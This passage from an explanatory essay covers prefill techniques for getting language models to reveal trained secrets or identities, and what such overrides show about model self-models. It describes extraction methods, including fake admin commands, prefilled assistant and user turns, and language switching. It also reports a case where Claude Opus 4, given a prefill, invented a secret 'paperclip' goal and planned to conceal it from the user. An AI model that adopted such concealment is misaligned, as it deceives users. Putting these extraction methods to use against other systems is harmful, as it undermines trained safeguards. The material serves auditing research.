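The researchers then asked directly for the secret, in questions that included fake error reports and administrator commands. A smaller model, the auditor, read each reply and guessed the secret. In one condition, it also saw how the secret-keeping model completed a prefilled opening such as "My secret is:". In another, the researchers prefilled the user's next turn instead, and the secret-keeping model continued it as the user.

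| Secret | Auditor saw only the reply | Prefilled assistant turn | Prefilled user turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 1.1% | 4.3% | 7.2% |
| Hidden instruction | 13.4% | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| User's gender | 50.5% | 95.5% | 97.7% |

The figures for the hidden instruction are similarity scores for the best of five guesses. The other figures are the shares of guesses that were correct. A random guess at the user's gender would be right half the time.

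The gender result is the most useful for the argument about identity. It averages over a "female" model and a "male" one, so an opening that always produced the answer "female" would have scored 50%. The score of 95.5% means that the completion depended on what each model had learned, and that the denial was a surface habit that hid this knowledge.

The hidden-instruction result is weaker evidence of recovered knowledge, because the encoded instruction was in the conversation and the original Llama model could already decode Base64 to some extent. The prefill may only have prompted the model to decode the instruction.

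The user-turn results suggest that the model's denial depended mainly on it writing as the assistant. Cywiński and colleagues tried the user-turn method because they expected the secrecy to be tied to the assistant persona, and it scored highest for all three secrets.

The secret-keeping models in this study were trained to give a false denial, so breaking it revealed something true. Identity training differs because a model that denies being Meridian-4 has learned a true denial, and a prefill that breaks it produces a false statement. The study therefore shows that a broken denial doesn't mean the model lacks the knowledge, but it doesn't show that a model under a false name still represents its real one.

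### When a prefill fails to find a secret

A prefill can stop a model from refusing without getting it to reveal the fact. After the prefilled opening, the secret-word models rarely refused, but they often gave a wrong word, such as "secret", because the opening needed some answer to complete it.

The models could still produce the right word, "gold." Neither asking for it in another language nor using the prefill worked alone, but combining them raised the success rate sharply. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that training had suppressed the English word in particular and left its translations available. A low score with one method is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

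Small changes in wording can also hide a secret. The researchers tried ten openings on the user-gender models, and the success rate ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%. The worst opening ended "My analysis shows your gender is" and the best ended "The gender I've concluded for you is". A researcher who tried only the worst one would have done no better than chance and might have decided that there was no secret.

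Cywiński and colleagues chose the best opening for each kind of model before their main test. This is reasonable for recovering a secret, but their high scores don't measure how well an arbitrary opening would work.

### A prefill that imposes its answer

Marks and colleagues give an example in which a prefilled opening almost certainly led the model to invent a secret goal. The user asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. The researchers began its reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued "making paperclips". It then wrote a plan to keep this goal hidden and gave the user an ordinary, friendly answer.

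Making paperclips is a stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training after pretraining would have encouraged this goal. They think the model more likely drew on the AI characters in its pretraining text to choose a goal that would suit an AI with a secret. They publish only one completion, so it is unclear how often the model would give this answer.

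The prefills "The gender I've concluded for you is" and "my secret goal of" both assume that the model has something it hasn't disclosed, and both leave the model to supply it. The first recovered a fact from the user-gender models, while the second led Claude Opus 4 to invent a goal. The wording of a prefill therefore can't show whether the model is revealing something it learned or making up an answer to fit the prefill. A researcher needs separate evidence of what the model had learned, such as a training record or a test that doesn't use the prefill.

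A prefill can also reveal something it did not impose. The paperclip prefill imposed the premise of a secret goal, but the model's choice of goal revealed something about the stories in its training data.

### Leaving the name blank

When a prefill ends at "My name is", the model has to supply the name, so its completion can provide evidence about what it learned. The prefill "I am Meridian-4" already contains a name supplied by the developer, so the completion can show what the model does with that name but not which name it would have chosen.

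Two copies of the same base model can make this comparison more exact. Suppose a developer trains one copy to call itself N and the other to use a different name. For any opening *o*, a researcher can calculate:

R = P(model uses N | *o*, copy trained as N) ÷ P(model uses N | *o*, copy trained under another name)

In an invented example, the copy with identity training might use N after "My name is" in 96% of replies, and the copy without it in 1%. R would be 96, so the name almost certainly came from identity training. If N is "Meridian-4" and the opening is "I am Meridian-4", both copies might keep using the name in 95% of replies. R would then be 1, because the opening would determine the name regardless of training. The "female" and "male" models in the secrets study provide the same kind of comparison.

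A blank opening such as "My name is" isn't neutral, though, because it implies that the speaker has a name, and most writers who use that phrase are human. In a role-play, the model would probably complete it with the character's name. In Danilov and colleagues' examples, Gemma calls itself Gemma by default and Lyra Silversong when playing an archivist. A model with weak identity training may also give the name of a better-known assistant.

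A prefill can impose part of an identity and leave the model to complete the rest. For example, "I am Meridian-4, made by" imposes a name and lets the model fill in the maker. If the model continues with its real maker's name, the prefill has revealed who made the model, even though it imposed the name.

### Controls for a name test

The following example, with invented results, compares two models that respond identically to a false name:

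| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its trained name after "My name is" | 97% | 30% |
| Gives its real maker after "I am", its trained name and "made by" | 99% | 55% |
| Gives an invented company after "I am Meridian-4, made by" | 95% | 95% |
| Gives its real maker in the next turn, when the user asks which company trained it | 90% | 8% |

A test that used only the false name would not distinguish Model A from Model B. Model A clearly has information about its identity and returns to it as soon as someone asks, so the prefill determined little more than one sentence. Model B had learned much less about itself. Saying that there is no identity beneath the denial is much closer to the truth for Model B, but the evidence for this comes from the blank opening and the true name, not the override.

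Prefilling the true name also helps to interpret answers to the later question. If Model B named its real maker in only 10% of later answers after that prefill, the 8% rate after "I am Meridian-4" would have little to do with the false name.

Each test needs several wordings because the ten openings about gender differed so much. The false-name test also needs more than one invented name, in case "Meridian-4" sounds like a real company's product.

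A prefill study should score direct claims to a wrong identity separately from role-played or hedged ones, as Krishna and Jain had their judge do. But they were looking for signs of a model's real origins, so they didn't count an invented name as a leak. A study of "Meridian-4" would need a separate category for it. They also treated a story as the model's own choice if the model introduced it, whereas in a prefill test the developer chose the opening.

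Later answers can be ambiguous too. If the user asks when Meridian Labs released the model, the model might say that it doesn't know its release date, which leaves the false name uncorrected. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) distinguishes replies that reject the premise, by explicitly denying or correcting it, from replies that abstain, by declining because the information is unavailable. A reply can reject the premise and still answer the user's underlying question. Only a rejection should count as a return to the real identity.

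### The simulator view

Researchers who agree on what a model does after a prefill may still disagree about what kind of thing has the identity. On the simulator view, which Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, the model is like an engine that produces characters, and any identity belongs to a character. In the strict form of this view, a chat model is still purely a predictor of text, even after all its later training. It infers from "I am Meridian-4" who is speaking and predicts what such a speaker would write next. On this account, an override is expected because there was never any identity outside the text.

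The best support for this view is how chat models behave outside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the bare text "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued as if the sentence were part of a computer file, producing several lines of formatting data instead of a poem. In their experience, chat models outside conversations typically behave much like models that have had only pretraining.

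Some of the model's trained preferences remain even when it isn't writing as the assistant. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide Claude Sonnet 4.5's task, either a harmless probability problem (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). They stopped the message just before the result and let the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, it substantially favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model it was built from mostly stayed near 50%.

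A model that only predicts text should have no bias towards coin flips landing in the assistant's favour. Defenders of the simulator view can reply that the assistant's traits have spread to the other characters the model writes, including the user. This is possible, but it gives up the strict form of the view, since one character's preferences then affect what the model writes for every character.

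### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues hold that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their view, most of what users see depends on this character's traits. They don't claim that this explains everything a chat model does, and they discuss several possibilities for what lies behind the character, including the simulator view.

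One explanation for why harmful prefills work is that once a reply starts to comply, the model infers that the Assistant is probably complying and continues accordingly. If the same applies to names, a model given a prefill with the name Meridian-4 would infer either that the Assistant is called Meridian-4 or that another character is speaking. In the first case, the Assistant's manner and values should stay the same under the new name.

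For one of their best pieces of evidence, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The model had learned a fact about a character and acted on it when given that character's name. Nobody has taught the chat model any such facts about Meridian-4, so that name should change its behaviour less.

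The persona selection model also offers one explanation for why a model might first deny a name and then accept it. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob for those questions, who wouldn't be lying. Similarly, the Assistant could truthfully deny being Meridian-4 and a character called Meridian-4 could truthfully accept the name, so the two answers wouldn't contradict each other.

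The theory is hard to test because it can explain almost any result. If the model keeps the false name, it can be interpreted as having adopted a new character or learned a new fact about the old one. If it returns to its real name, this can be interpreted as the Assistant correcting itself. Marks and colleagues also attribute many strange errors to the model's limited ability to play its part, which rules out more possible counterexamples. They acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports their theory. To make the theory testable for names, they would need to predict which prefills will change the character and which will only rename it.

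### Self-models as changeable causes

A third possibility is that the model has a self-model, a representation of what it is, which affects its behaviour even though a sentence can replace it. Lehr and colleagues defend a view like this. They suggest that persona prompts may get past a model's safety training because they "successfully overwrite a model's instantiated identity", not because the model is playing a role. They don't claim that models are conscious or have a human sense of self.

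The study's strongest evidence is that the names a model treats as its own and the names it prefers change together. When a system prompt identified GPT-4o as Gemini, its score for linking "GPT" with words such as "me" and "mine" fell from 0.981 to 0.058, and its preference for GPT reversed. Gemini adopted the ChatGPT identity only partly, and it lost most of its preference for Gemini without reversing it.

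The models' ratings in the three invented business decisions also followed the assigned identity. In 20 of 24 tests, the models rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher. The assigned identity had a clearly significant effect in 11 of the 12 versions of the experiment.

These experiments show that the sentence in the system prompt caused the change, but not that it did so through a self-model. The sentence could have separately changed the model's preferences and the words it associates with "me", or it could have started a role-play that the controls failed to rule out. Without a name in its prompt, GPT-4o still paired positive words with "me", but it showed no preference for the name "GPT". If it had a self-model in that condition, that self-model doesn't seem to have included the model name it had learned in training.

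An assigned self-description can be fairly stable. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* found that models often preferred to keep even a contradictory one, though the pattern was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulator view would predict this too, because the description was in the prompt.

### Tests that could separate the theories

All three theories are consistent with a prefilled name replacing the trained one, so comparing them requires other results. The predictions below are inferences, because none of the theories was developed to explain prefilled names.

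| Test | Strict simulator view | Persona selection model | Changeable self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same prefilled conversation to the pretrained model | Similar to the chat model once both have enough context about the speaker | The chat model stays closer to the Assistant's manner and values | No firm prediction |
| Offer a choice between Meridian Labs and a rival after the prefill | Chooses what the text suggests this speaker would choose | Favours Meridian Labs if that suits the character | Favours Meridian Labs, because the model now treats it as its own maker |
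| Compare the activations with those for a story character called Meridian-4 | Mostly the same representations for both | Much in common, plus some that training added for the Assistant | A separate representation of the model's own identity, which also affects its preferences |

The choice between companies is the easiest test, but it distinguishes the theories least, since all three could explain a preference for Meridian Labs. Comparing activations would be more informative. A researcher could look for a pattern that appears when the model claims to be Meridian-4 but not when a story character does, and then remove it without changing the text. If the preference for Meridian Labs disappeared while the model could still describe the story character accurately, that would be good evidence for a self-model. If removing the pattern impaired the description just as much, the model was probably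 using the same representation for itself and the character.
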